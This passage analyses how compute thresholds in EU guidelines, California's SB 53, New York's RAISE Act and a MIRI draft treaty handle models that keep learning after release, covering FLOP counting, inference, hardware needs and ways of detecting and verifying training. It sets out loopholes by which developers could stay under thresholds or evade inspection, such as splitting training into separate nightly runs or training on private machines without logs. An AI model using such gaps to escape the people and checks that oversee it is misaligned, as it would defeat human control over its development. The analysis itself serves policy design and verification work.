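The European count works differently if someone other than the original developer trains the model further. Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the modified version, with the legal duties that follow. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose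 model. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, so a fixed figure would be stricter for companies that modify large models. But the fraction leaves a gap. Suppose a second company takes the chatbot, which was originally trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and does all the learning after release. The combined total reaches 10^25 on day 17, but the second company doesn't pass a third of the original computation, 3 × 10^24, until day 50. For the 33 days in between, the model is over the threshold, but the original developer has stayed below it and the second company does not yet count as a provider under the rough test.

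The section does not explain how to treat a company that trains a little every night. The company becomes a provider after 50 days if all its updates count as one modification, but never does if each night's update counts separately. This question applies in practice to Cursor's newer Composer models, because they build on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The right size for the fraction is also uncertain. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original computation. It found that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original computation improved performance by about 2%, which was statistically significant. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. o1 had extra training in step-by-step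 reasoning, which Epoch AI guesses took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training computation. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this guess, and some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. Even so, thresholds of a third and 15% both look too high to catch every important change.

### California and New York

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its computing threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that a developer could therefore stop pre-training just below the threshold and make up the difference with fine-tuning.

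California closed that loophole in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced models. The law covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies", with no cut-off at release. If the invented chatbot kept learning at the same pace, it would reach 10^26 operations a little over four years after release.

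New York's RAISE Act has the same rule. The wording was in the bill introduced in January 2026 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and the law firm Davis Polk confirms that the final threshold includes later training and fine-tuning. The governor signed the amended act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

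For personal models, the phrase "the developer applies" plainly covers updates that a company makes to a customer's weights on the company's own servers. Training that customers do on their own machines appears to fall outside the original developer's count.

Both states also require a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a covered model. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. A developer that changes its model slightly every few hours might never make a substantial modification in one step, even if the model had changed a great deal since the last report. The developer could detect this gradual change by comparing each version with the last one it reported on, but neither law requires this.

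California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether developers can know before training or deployment that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this, both of which are harder when a system keeps learning after release.

### The MIRI thresholds

The lowest limits considered here come from a proposed treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt on developing AI that is far smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think that such a system could cause human extinction. Their draft has three thresholds, which the invented chatbot would pass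 quickly if all its learning after release counted as one run:

| Threshold | What happens above it | Time for the chatbot to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve and may monitor it | 4 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP, for post-training | Prohibited | 40 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | 17 days |

The post-training limit is mainly for models that exist before the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those have public weights. A treaty couldn't stop people from using such models, so it would instead stop them from making large changes to them.

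Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights through gradients or other methods of search and learning. Cursor's reinforcement learning would qualify, and the edits in Ling's experiment probably would too. But the limits apply to each run separately, and the articles on definitions and training have no rule for adding up the computation from successive runs.

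If the chatbot's developer treats each day's update as a separate run, every run takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP and stays below both prohibition thresholds, however long the training continues. Inspectors would still have to approve each run, but they could not do so as the draft requires, because the developer must submit all the training data before a run begins and users won't have typed that data yet. If the developer updates the model every hour instead, each run takes 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP and needs no approval.

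Treaty negotiators could account for continued training by adding up all the computation used to train a model and its descendants. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP counting needs more precise rules.

### Whether answering users counts as training

So far the chatbot's total includes only training, but the chatbot also used computation to hold the conversations it learned from. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether thresholds should cover post-training and inference as well as pre-training.

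If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples to find the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to make the selection. The same reasoning fits Cursor's method well, since each update depends on fresh suggestions from the current model, including those that users reject. By this reasoning, every private answer that feeds an update is synthetic data, and the developer should count the computation used to produce it.

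Against this, the customers wanted those answers anyway. A developer that generates 100 samples for training wouldn't otherwise have generated any, whereas a chatbot would have handled the same requests with its weights frozen. The Commission's guidelines don't deal with answers that serve both purposes. The choice makes a large difference to the invented chatbot:

| What the developer counts | FLOP per day | Days of learning to reach 10^25 |
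|---|---|---|
| Training passes only | 6 × 10^22 | 167 |
| Training, plus handling the tokens it learns from | 8 × 10^22 | 125 |
| Training, plus handling all tokens | 2.6 × 10^23 | 38 |

If all inference counted, a model could cross the threshold through heavy use alone. The same chatbot with frozen weights would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 in 50 days without learning anything. Pistillo and Villalobos do recommend taking inference into account, but their reason is that a developer can partly make up for less training by letting a model compute for longer on each answer.

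Leaving out all inference can also miss computation used to improve the model. A developer could have its model work at length on difficult problems, keep the best solutions and train briefly on those. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) considers this route to stronger models harder to dismiss than the extra ability gained from longer answers alone. A workable compromise is to count inference that the developer runs for the model to learn from and exclude inference that customers request. The developer would then need to record the purpose of each computation, and a regulator would have to trust or check those records.

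### A million personal copies

As a second invented example, suppose a developer gives each of a million users a personal copy of the same model, and each copy uses 10^19 FLOP of training to learn from its own user. If the model has 100 billion active weights, that is enough to train on about 17 million tokens, or 46,000 a day for a year. Together the copies use 10^25 FLOP, although none of them comes near any threshold through its own learning.

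A regulator could count this per copy, per developer or per period. Leaving the original training aside, the two examples come out as follows:

| Unit | Chatbot with one set of weights | Million personal copies | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per copy | 10^25 after 167 days | 10^19 each after a year | The same harmful change in many copies |
| Per developer | 10^25 after 167 days | 10^25 after a year | Training by customers on their own machines |
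| Per copy and month | 1.8 × 10^24 | Under 10^18 | Slow learning that adds up over years |

Counting each copy's computation separately comes closest to measuring the ability of a particular model, which is the purpose of a threshold. A copy that has learned one accountant's habits gains nothing from what the other 999,999 copies have learned. But if the developer's training method rewards giving in to users' objections, it could weaken refusals in every copy at once, and no single copy's total would show it.

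The per-developer count would draw attention to a problem of that scale. But it would also add together computation from separate models, even though no single model has learned from all of it, and a company with enough customers would pass any threshold. Regulators who want to supervise companies with that much reach can do so more directly. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations as one alternative to perfecting the count, and California already imposes some duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

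The European rules could treat the copies as one model or separately, depending on who trains them. If the developer trains them on its own servers, the European Commission seems to regard them as one model, because anything the developer does after pre-training belongs to the same lifecycle. The Commission doesn't say whether to add together the training done on parallel copies. If users control the weights and train the copies themselves, each user is a separate modifier, and each user's training is far below the threshold of a third of the original computation.

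The case for adding together the computation used by separate copies is much stronger if the developer combines what the copies have learned. The Annex requires developers that merge weights to include the computation used to train each set of weights. Merging a million copies could therefore combine their small totals into one large total, just when a single model could benefit from all that learning.

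### A total that only grows

A running total of training computation never falls, even when the model forgets what it learned. A modest news assistant with 10 billion active weights that learns from 10^11 tokens a day uses 6 × 10^21 FLOP a day and reaches 10^25 FLOP in about four and a half years. By then it may know this week's news but have forgotten most of what it learned in its first year. Much smaller systems would take centuries, so the problem affects large products first, but any system that keeps learning will eventually cross a fixed threshold, regardless of its capabilities.

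The level of ability that a computation threshold corresponds to also changes over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. The total counts computation used for training ten years ago the same as today's, though the same amount probably achieved far less then.

One remedy is to reset the count after each full evaluation, so that the total measures how much training has happened since anyone last examined the system. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP between evaluations, the invented chatbot would need one every 17 days and the news assistant one every five and a half months. The limit could also be a share of the original training, as in the rules for modifiers, though judging by o1, even a tenth may be too much. Resets make sense only if the evaluation is thorough, since the new count excludes the training that produced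 any fault the evaluation missed. Regulators should also keep the lifetime total on file, so that a developer can't use frequent, superficial tests to hide years of accumulated learning.

Another remedy is to limit the rate of training, such as the FLOP a system may use for learning each month. A system won't exceed a monthly limit just because it has been training for a long time, and a developer that suddenly speeds up can be noticed. But under a limit of 10^24 FLOP a month, a developer could use 9 × 10^23 every month and pass a total of 10^25 within a year without breaking the limit.

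Some treaty proposals already limit speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, lists two that do. One would regulate activity above 10^17 FLOP per second and prohibit it above 10^19, and the other sets those limits at 10^18 and 10^20. The chatbot's learning averages 7 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so it would be regulated under the first proposal but not the second. If answering users (inference) counts too, the average is 3 × 10^18, and both would regulate it. A treaty that limits speed therefore still has to specify whether inference counts.

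The most direct remedy is to test what the system can do. MIRI would prefer in principle to limit abilities, but it objects that developers can measure an ability only after training has produced it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Learning after release makes this objection more serious, because users may encounter a new ability before any evaluator does. Computation is still useful as an early signal that the system needs testing.

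European law already combines a computation threshold with a judgment of capability to some extent. Using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that a model matches the most advanced ones, and the developer may present evidence that it doesn't. The European Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve, so the news assistant's developer would have a good case. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. For a model that learns every day, the developer and the Commission would need to agree in advance on how much change is substantial.

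## Working out what hardware the learning needs

A FLOP count measures how much training a system has had, but doesn't show what kind of hardware did it. Whether governments can keep focusing on the largest clusters depends on how much training the chips that serve users could do. Those chips already account for part of the risk, because even a frozen model usually performs better when it computes for longer.

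### What a frozen model gains from more inference

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and their answers tend to improve as the chains get longer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers two uses for this extra inference. A company can use it to answer customers' requests after release, or internally to produce training material for its next model.

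For requests after release, Ord relies on an estimate that ten times as much inference helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. An earlier version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives this as a rule of thumb:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If someone trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then runs it with 10,000 times the normal inference, the rule adds 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, to the exponent. The model then performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, although its training stayed below both the European and Californian thresholds. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, also warns that developers can reach the most advanced abilities by combining a small training run with heavy inference.

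That depends on how far the rule holds. Ord acknowledges that current techniques often stop helping after a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla looked for that limit in August 2026, using public results from four benchmarks. He grouped the results by how many tokens the models had written and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Longer answers scored higher, but each increase in length raised scores by less than the one before, until they levelled off. This was true of models from every half-year he examined. Models with more training also scored higher at any given length of answer.

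To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the less trained models needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times the training computation needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that one order of magnitude of training computation can replace 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, but these two figures differ by a factor of about 14, or only 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both estimates are close to Ord's. The disagreement is about whether a frozen model can make good use of 10,000 times more inference, and Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that it can't. Ord's counterexample is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much inference as o1-mini, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving one frozen model more inference.

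Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation needed for inference, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. If the tenfold cut in training computation came equally from fewer weights and fewer training tokens, the smaller model would have about a third as many weights. Running it for 14 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the computation.

The benefit varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released together, the larger trained with nine times as much computation. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. So extra inference seems to help a weak model least on hard problems, which is mildly reassuring if the most dangerous tasks are hard ones. However, the benchmarks lean towards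 science and mathematics, the training figures for most closed models are estimates, and the analysis doesn't cover systems that try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

Using more inference to raise performance makes every request more expensive. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord imagines a system that would cost $1 an hour to run if its ability came from training, but costs $10,000 an hour because it uses 10,000 times as much inference instead. Few people could afford to use such a system widely, but a criminal who needs answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, might still be able to pay for them.

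The extra inference can also be spread across several sites, so Ord expects that governments would learn less from tracking the largest datacentres, and that export controls on chips and checks on cloud customers would work less well. With frozen models, then, inference chips determine how many people can use an ability and how intensively they can use it, while most of the ability still comes from the training run.

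### Training on the better answers

The plateau in Ruiloba Portilla's data is the limit of what one fixed set of weights can do with more time. A system that trains on its best answers begins the next task with better weights and may have a higher limit, so his result may not apply to models that learn.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, is the clearest example. It began as a neural network with random weights, which judged positions and suggested moves at a glance. Ord describes how it improved:

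1. The network guided a search through possible moves and replies. The search called on the network thousands of times and chose better moves than the network could alone.
2. The program played 25,000 games against itself in this way.
3. It then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the winner of each game.
4. The improved network guided the search in the next round.

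Researchers call the search step amplification and the training step distillation. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was then 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Even without search, the final network played at 3,055, the level of a professional. This method also had a ceiling, but it was far higher than longer searches with the original network could have reached.

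Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program always had a reliable signal to learn from. A language model has such a signal in parts of mathematics and programming, but not in most other work. Ord thinks that with language models the process might stall quickly, require ever larger models or work only in a few fields. As of October 2025, he had seen no laboratory succeed with it, which he took as a reason for doubt.

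Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions are improving for training models on material that models generate. Developers increasingly choose smaller models than they would if they considered training alone, which makes inference cheaper. The cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though his estimates vary widely. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of generating training material, but his data can't show whether any developer repeatedly feeds that material back into training.

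This method of learning does most of its computation on inference hardware. A search that calls the network 1,000 times takes about 2,000 FLOP per weight, while training once on the result takes about 6. An operator could therefore use thousands of scattered inference machines to search for good answers, then train on those answers in one much smaller cluster. Cursor divides the work in a similar way, training each update on data from programmers' daily use of its models.

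### Fitting the training into memory

Whether the inference machines could do the training as well depends first on memory. The model that edited its own weights on one chip in Fan's experiment has 27 billion weights, which is a convenient size for working this out. Running it at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight takes 54 GB. Training all its weights with Adam, a standard optimiser (the program that calculates each change to the weights), takes 16 bytes per weight:

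| What the machine stores | Running | Full training | Training an adapter of 100 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights at 16 bits | 54 GB | 54 GB | 54 GB |
| Gradients (how each trained weight should change) | None | 54 GB | 0.2 GB |
| A more precise copy of the trained weights | None | 108 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Two running averages of past gradients | None | 216 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Total | 54 GB | 432 GB | About 56 GB |

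The precise copy of the weights is needed because a common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits. If an update changes a weight by a tenth of a percent, rounding erases the change, and thousands of small updates could be lost this way. The running averages keep the weights from swinging with each new batch of examples.

All three totals leave out working memory. During inference, the machine stores intermediate results for each open conversation. In training, it stores the signals from every layer until the backward pass has used them, which can take tens of gigabytes more when the texts are long. Programmers can save some of that memory by recalculating the signals when the backward pass needs them.

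Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. One H100 can run this model and, with short texts, train an adapter for it. Full training needs at least six, and servers commonly hold eight, so an ordinary inference server has enough memory to retrain the whole model. For larger models too, full training at these precisions takes eight times as much memory as running the model, so anyone with enough chips to run eight copies has roughly enough to train one. Running a model with a trillion weights takes 25 H100s, and fully training it takes 200.

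An operator without enough chips can keep part of the data in the computer's ordinary memory and move it to the chip when needed, though this is slower. Yuan and colleagues go much further in *MegaTrain* (2026), a paper listed in the *'AI hardware' directory* on the writer Gwern's website. According to the paper's title, their method trains models with more than 100 billion weights at full precision on a single chip.

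Adapters save so much memory because they store a change to the weights in compressed form. A model stores its weights in large grids, and one with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million of them. A common type of adapter, the low-rank adapter, leaves the grid unchanged and trains two narrow strips, each 5,000 by 16. The software multiplies the strips together and adds the result to the grid. Together, the strips contain 160,000 weights, less than 1% of the number in the grid. An adapter can easily learn a company's style or vocabulary. It is less certain how much new ability one could hold, but Ling's experiment, which changed 16 numbers, shows that a small edit can matter a great deal when a model already has most of an ability.

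### Speed and the links between chips

An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a well-run training program might achieve 40% of that. Training the 27-billion-weight model takes 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so one chip could process about 2,500 tokens a second. A personal copy that learned from 46,000 tokens a day, like those in the example of a million users, would need less than 20 seconds of training a day. Pre-training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take the chip about 130 years.

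One chip can therefore keep up with what thousands of people teach a model, but producing the original model takes many chips that exchange results as they work. Usually, each chip or group of chips processes different examples with its own copy of the weights, and they combine their gradients before every update.

For this model, each copy has about 54 GB of gradients to send. Links between servers in a training cluster commonly carry around 50 GB a second, so sending the gradients takes about a second. Over an office internet connection of one gigabit per second, it would take more than seven minutes for each update, and a long training run may need hundreds of thousands of updates. The adapter's gradients, at 0.2 GB, would take less than two seconds over the same connection. Scattered inference machines could train an adapter together fairly easily, but to train all the weights they would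 need methods that exchange gradients much less often.

Faster chips don't remove the problem of moving data. A comment on the essay *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* gives a geometric reason. A flat chip's computing capacity grows with its area, while its connections to the outside grow only with the length of its edge. As designers add computing capacity to a chip, moving data on and off it becomes the harder part.

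Training and inference use the same basic operation, multiplying large grids of numbers, so a general-purpose AI chip that can run a model can also help train one. A chip designed purely for inference may have less memory or slower links, or support only number formats too coarse for small updates. These limits would make full training slow or impractical, but the owner could still use the chip to generate training material, and many such chips could probably still train adapters. A government that restricted only chips sold for training would therefore leave a good deal of learning unrestricted.

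### The cost of running personal weights

Training a personal copy takes seconds, but running one efficiently is harder. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from its memory. The essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) quotes rough figures from Jacob Cannell for chips of about 2022, which could do up to 10^15 operations a second but fetch only 10^12 bytes a second from memory. At those speeds, fetching 54 GB of weights takes 54 thousandths of a second and the arithmetic for one token takes a thousandth of that, so a chip that serves one person spends 99.9% of its time waiting for memory.

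Companies avoid the waste by answering many people at once, in a batch. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for a thousand conversations, which works only if they all use the same weights. Dwarkesh estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, needs a batch of more than 2,400. It needs more conversations per batch because it uses only some of its weights for each token, so each fetched weight is used in only some of the conversations. He estimates that serving a single user with a private set of weights is at least 100 times less efficient.

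On these figures, only very large customers would get separate weights, and the learning would stay with a few operators. But Dwarkesh says the penalty applies only if personal learning has to change the full weights. With adapters, everyone shares the main model. For 1,000 users of the 27-billion-weight model, each round of tokens would involve fetching 54 GB of shared weights and 200 GB of adapters, compared with 54,000 GB for 1,000 full copies.

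The penalty also matters less to someone who already owns the hardware. A hobbyist whose gaming computer is idle most of the day loses little by running a private model inefficiently. And a group that wants one dangerous model for its own use needs only one set of weights and doesn't have to run it profitably.

The cost of training the base model has a similar weakness as a safeguard, because it limits who can make the model but not who can have it. Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that systems built on the most expensive training runs will stay ahead, which favours the few companies that can pay for them. But once a company publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, or has them stolen, whoever holds them needs only the hardware for running the model and for any further learning.

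### Byrnes's argument for small hardware

The estimates so far assume that a learning system starts from a large language model. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make AI safe, expects the most dangerous systems to start from almost nothing. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that AI with the full range of human ability will need a kind of learning that nobody has discovered yet, and that once someone finds it, such AI will need "frighteningly little" computation.

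Byrnes begins with the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure. Because the genome that carries the instructions for it is also fairly small, he infers that the learning method behind human intelligence must be relatively simple. People used that one method to invent farming, science and rockets, though evolution had prepared them for none of these. He argues that language models lack this method and get almost all their power from imitating human text, and that developers make up for the lack with vast amounts of computing and engineering.

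If researchers find the method, Byrnes expects training from scratch to take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. He uses GPT-4 as his reference point, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new method would take 2 × 10^22. He thinks one gaming chip might be enough, though researchers would more likely use around ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40% of their rated speed, ten H100s would need about two months, roughly four times as long, but estimates this rough can easily be off by that much.

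This would make regulation much harder. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train such a system. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where every giant datacentre was and what it was running.

In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that between 10^13 and 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) each second, and he allows one operation for each. He believes that software using the brain's methods directly would need far fewer operations, perhaps a hundredth as many. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers in far fewer steps than it would need to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He therefore treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit. The RTX 4090, a gaming chip from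 2022, is rated at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. He gave a 75% chance that a gaming computer with this chip could run an AI with human-level ability at human speed.

Memory is a weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 GB of useful information. He raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader mentioned people such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. That is more than the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory, but Byrnes stands by his conclusion. Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 chips, mainly because of memory. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the chip reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment.

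Byrnes himself raises the larger doubt that researchers might miss one of the brain's important principles but still build a working system by using orders of magnitude more hardware.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects this to happen. In the commenter's view, researchers would have a crude version of the new method before an efficient one, and would probably combine the crude version with language models and run it on the largest clusters available. The commenter predicts that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming chip, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train one that automates large parts of AI research. Byrnes had already answered a similar point in 2023, arguing that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a university group might find the efficient method first and take it as far as its own machines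 allowed.

No experiment has settled this disagreement, which matters to a regulator mostly for timing. If the reply is right, the first warning would come from large clusters, even if small machines were eventually enough, but if Byrnes is right, there might be no such warning. He guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away and admits that nobody knows.

### The human brain as a yardstick

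Joseph Carlsmith made a more cautious estimate in Open Philanthropy's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One counts the operations needed to reproduce what the brain's cells do, and others start from the brain's energy use or from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible and thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21.

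A person learns for decades, so the total for a lifetime of learning is the speed multiplied by the time. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% use would take about a month. The answer changes greatly with the speed assumed for the brain:

| Assumed speed and length of learning | Total | 1,000 H100s at 40% use | Ten H100s at 40% use |
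|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP per second for 30 years | 10^22 FLOP | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10^14 for 20 years (Byrnes's figures) | 6 × 10^22 | 2 days | 6 months |
| 10^15 for 30 years | 10^24 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10^17 for 30 years | 10^26 | 8 years | 800 years |

The middle estimate of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and equal to the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training. That much computation would require a modest cluster by current standards. At the low end, a small company could complete the learning in a month with ten chips, while at the high end, finishing in a reasonable time would take far more than 1,000 chips.

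Carlsmith's figures estimate the computing power needed to do what a brain does, given the right software and enough memory. They don't show that anyone knows how to write that software. Present methods of training AI also differ greatly from how people grow up. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain uses in a year of work. For AI, it cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate, based on language models, that the same ratio is several hundred million.

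The brain also has a head start, because evolution settled its basic design before birth. Programmers would have to find an equivalent design by trial and error, and each failed attempt would use computation. A laboratory might need a thousand chips for the final run and many more for the years of experiments before it. Once it published the method, the next group would need only the hardware for the final run.

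### Which machines matter in each case

When a system learns on top of a large language model, most of its ability comes from a training run that only a large cluster could carry out. One H100 running continuously at 40% utilization would take about 80 years to add 10^24 FLOP, and a server with eight would take ten. But a company serving customers with 100,000 such chips could add 10^25 FLOP in about two months by using 5% of their time for learning. The inference chips that could change a model most are therefore those in large fleets controlled by one operator. Few operators have such fleets, and a regulator could extend its reporting rules from their training clusters to their inference machines.

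Small machines would still matter if a small change could make a model dangerous. A few hours on one server may be enough to weaken a model's refusals or improve an ability it nearly had. Restricting that server would achieve little, because any machine that can run the model could probably make the same changes. Regulators have more influence earlier, when a developer decides whether to publish the weights and how well to protect them. Detecting learning on such machines is a separate problem.

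A system that could learn nearly everything from scratch with Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP would leave governments with much less to control. It would need no expensive base model, and ten chips could train it in about two months. Controls on large clusters could still help during the early, inefficient stage that the reply to Byrnes predicts. Later, these controls would mainly affect how many copies someone could run and how far a large company could stay ahead of a small one.

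Ordinary progress also reduces the computation needed, but more slowly. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, it will fall a thousandfold in a little over six years. Training a model as capable as GPT-4 was in 2022 would then take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the end of 2028, even without a new kind of learning. The same decline would apply to later models that are more dangerous than GPT-4, which didn't prove catastrophic. A regulator who relies on large clusters should therefore track how much computation it takes to reproduce the most worrying abilities, and expect the protection to weaken as that figure falls.

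## Detecting learning on deployed hardware

A regulator who knows which machines matter still has to find out whether they are learning. Learning after release would make training harder to detect, but how much harder depends on how the learning is done. A developer that retrains a single model on data from all its users leaves nearly as many traces as today's training runs, while a model that learns on a customer's laptop leaves almost none.

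### The signs of a training run

Five things give a large training run away today:

- The developer has to buy or rent thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make.
- The chips draw a lot of power, usually in a regular rhythm, because they all compute at once and then pause to exchange results.
- The run lasts for weeks or months.
- The chips send each other huge amounts of data.
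- If the developer rents the cluster, the cloud company has contracts, bills and usage records.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, steady use near their top speed, and the pattern of communication between them as signs of training. These signs depend on the scale of the computation as much as on whether it is training, so a system that learns in small steps may show few of them.

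How many remain depends on how a company organises the learning. It might retrain one set of weights centrally on data from all its users, as Cursor does. It might instead host separate weights for each customer, or let the weights change on the user's own machine.

| Sign | Pooled retraining | Separate weights, hosted by a provider | The user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Large, but they don't show how much of the hardware is for learning | Large, but the provider needs the chips to serve customers anyway | Ordinary computers, too many to track |
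| Power draw | A regular rhythm at the site that retrains | Short bursts that may need a sensor near each chip | Nobody measures it |
| Duration | Repeated updates with no final date | Seconds or minutes a day for each customer | Seconds, or overnight while the machine is idle |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy during each update | Little, because one server can do the training | Little or none |
| Records | Logs of each checkpoint, and cloud bills if the developer rents | Logs and bills for each customer | None, unless the software reports to its maker |

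Pooled retraining stays visible because it requires many chips under one developer's control. The hypothetical chatbot that trains on 10^11 tokens a day would need about 1,700 H100s running around the clock at 40% of their rated speed. If a provider hosts a million personal copies of the 27-billion-weight model and each trains for less than 20 seconds a day, together they use as much computing as about 210 chips running around the clock, which is easy to overlook in a large fleet. But the provider still knows which weights it changed and when, and a regulator can demand its logs.

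Private machines have no such logs. Ansari notes that a model running on a user's computer without a network service has no common point where anyone could monitor it. The biggest loss of visibility therefore comes when the weights leave the provider's servers.

If the system began as a large language model, its original training run is as visible as before in all three arrangements. A regulator would still know which powerful models exist and who made them, but might not know what happened to the weights afterwards.

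### Fingerprints of the weights

Much of the work on checking training starts from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory and that developers keep records of how they trained their models. Inspectors could then compare the two. He also wanted governments to track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could train on a large stock of unknown hardware.

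A simpler check for released models is a weight commitment. The developer gives the regulator a fingerprint of the tested model, which reveals nothing useful about the weights. At agreed intervals, an inspector or a trusted part of the chip compares this fingerprint with that of the weights in use.

This check works well for a frozen model because any mismatch is evidence that the operator broke the rules. If the operator is allowed to keep training, every check produces a mismatch and the regulator learns nothing from it.

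The developer could instead submit fingerprints of every checkpoint and of the data used in each update. An inspector would choose some updates at random, repeat each one from the checkpoint before it, and check whether the result matched the checkpoint after it. The comparison would need some tolerance, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

A model that changed every five hours, the pace at which Cursor can update Composer, would have about 1,750 updates a year. If the developer had misreported 1% of them, an inspector who repeated 300 chosen at random would have at least a 95% chance of finding a misreported update. But this would take about a sixth of the computation the developer used for all the updates. Repeating 30 would take a tenth as much computation as repeating 300, but would find a misreported update only about a quarter of the time.

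Storing the fingerprints is easy even with separate weights for each customer. A million customers with daily updates would produce 365 million fingerprints a year, taking up about 12 GB at 32 bytes each. Keeping the training data is harder, but an inspector can repeat an update only if the provider has kept the customer's conversations.

The operator could also fingerprint the notes in external memory, but they may change after every session, and a new fingerprint wouldn't show whether the change was harmless.

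### Running the same requests again

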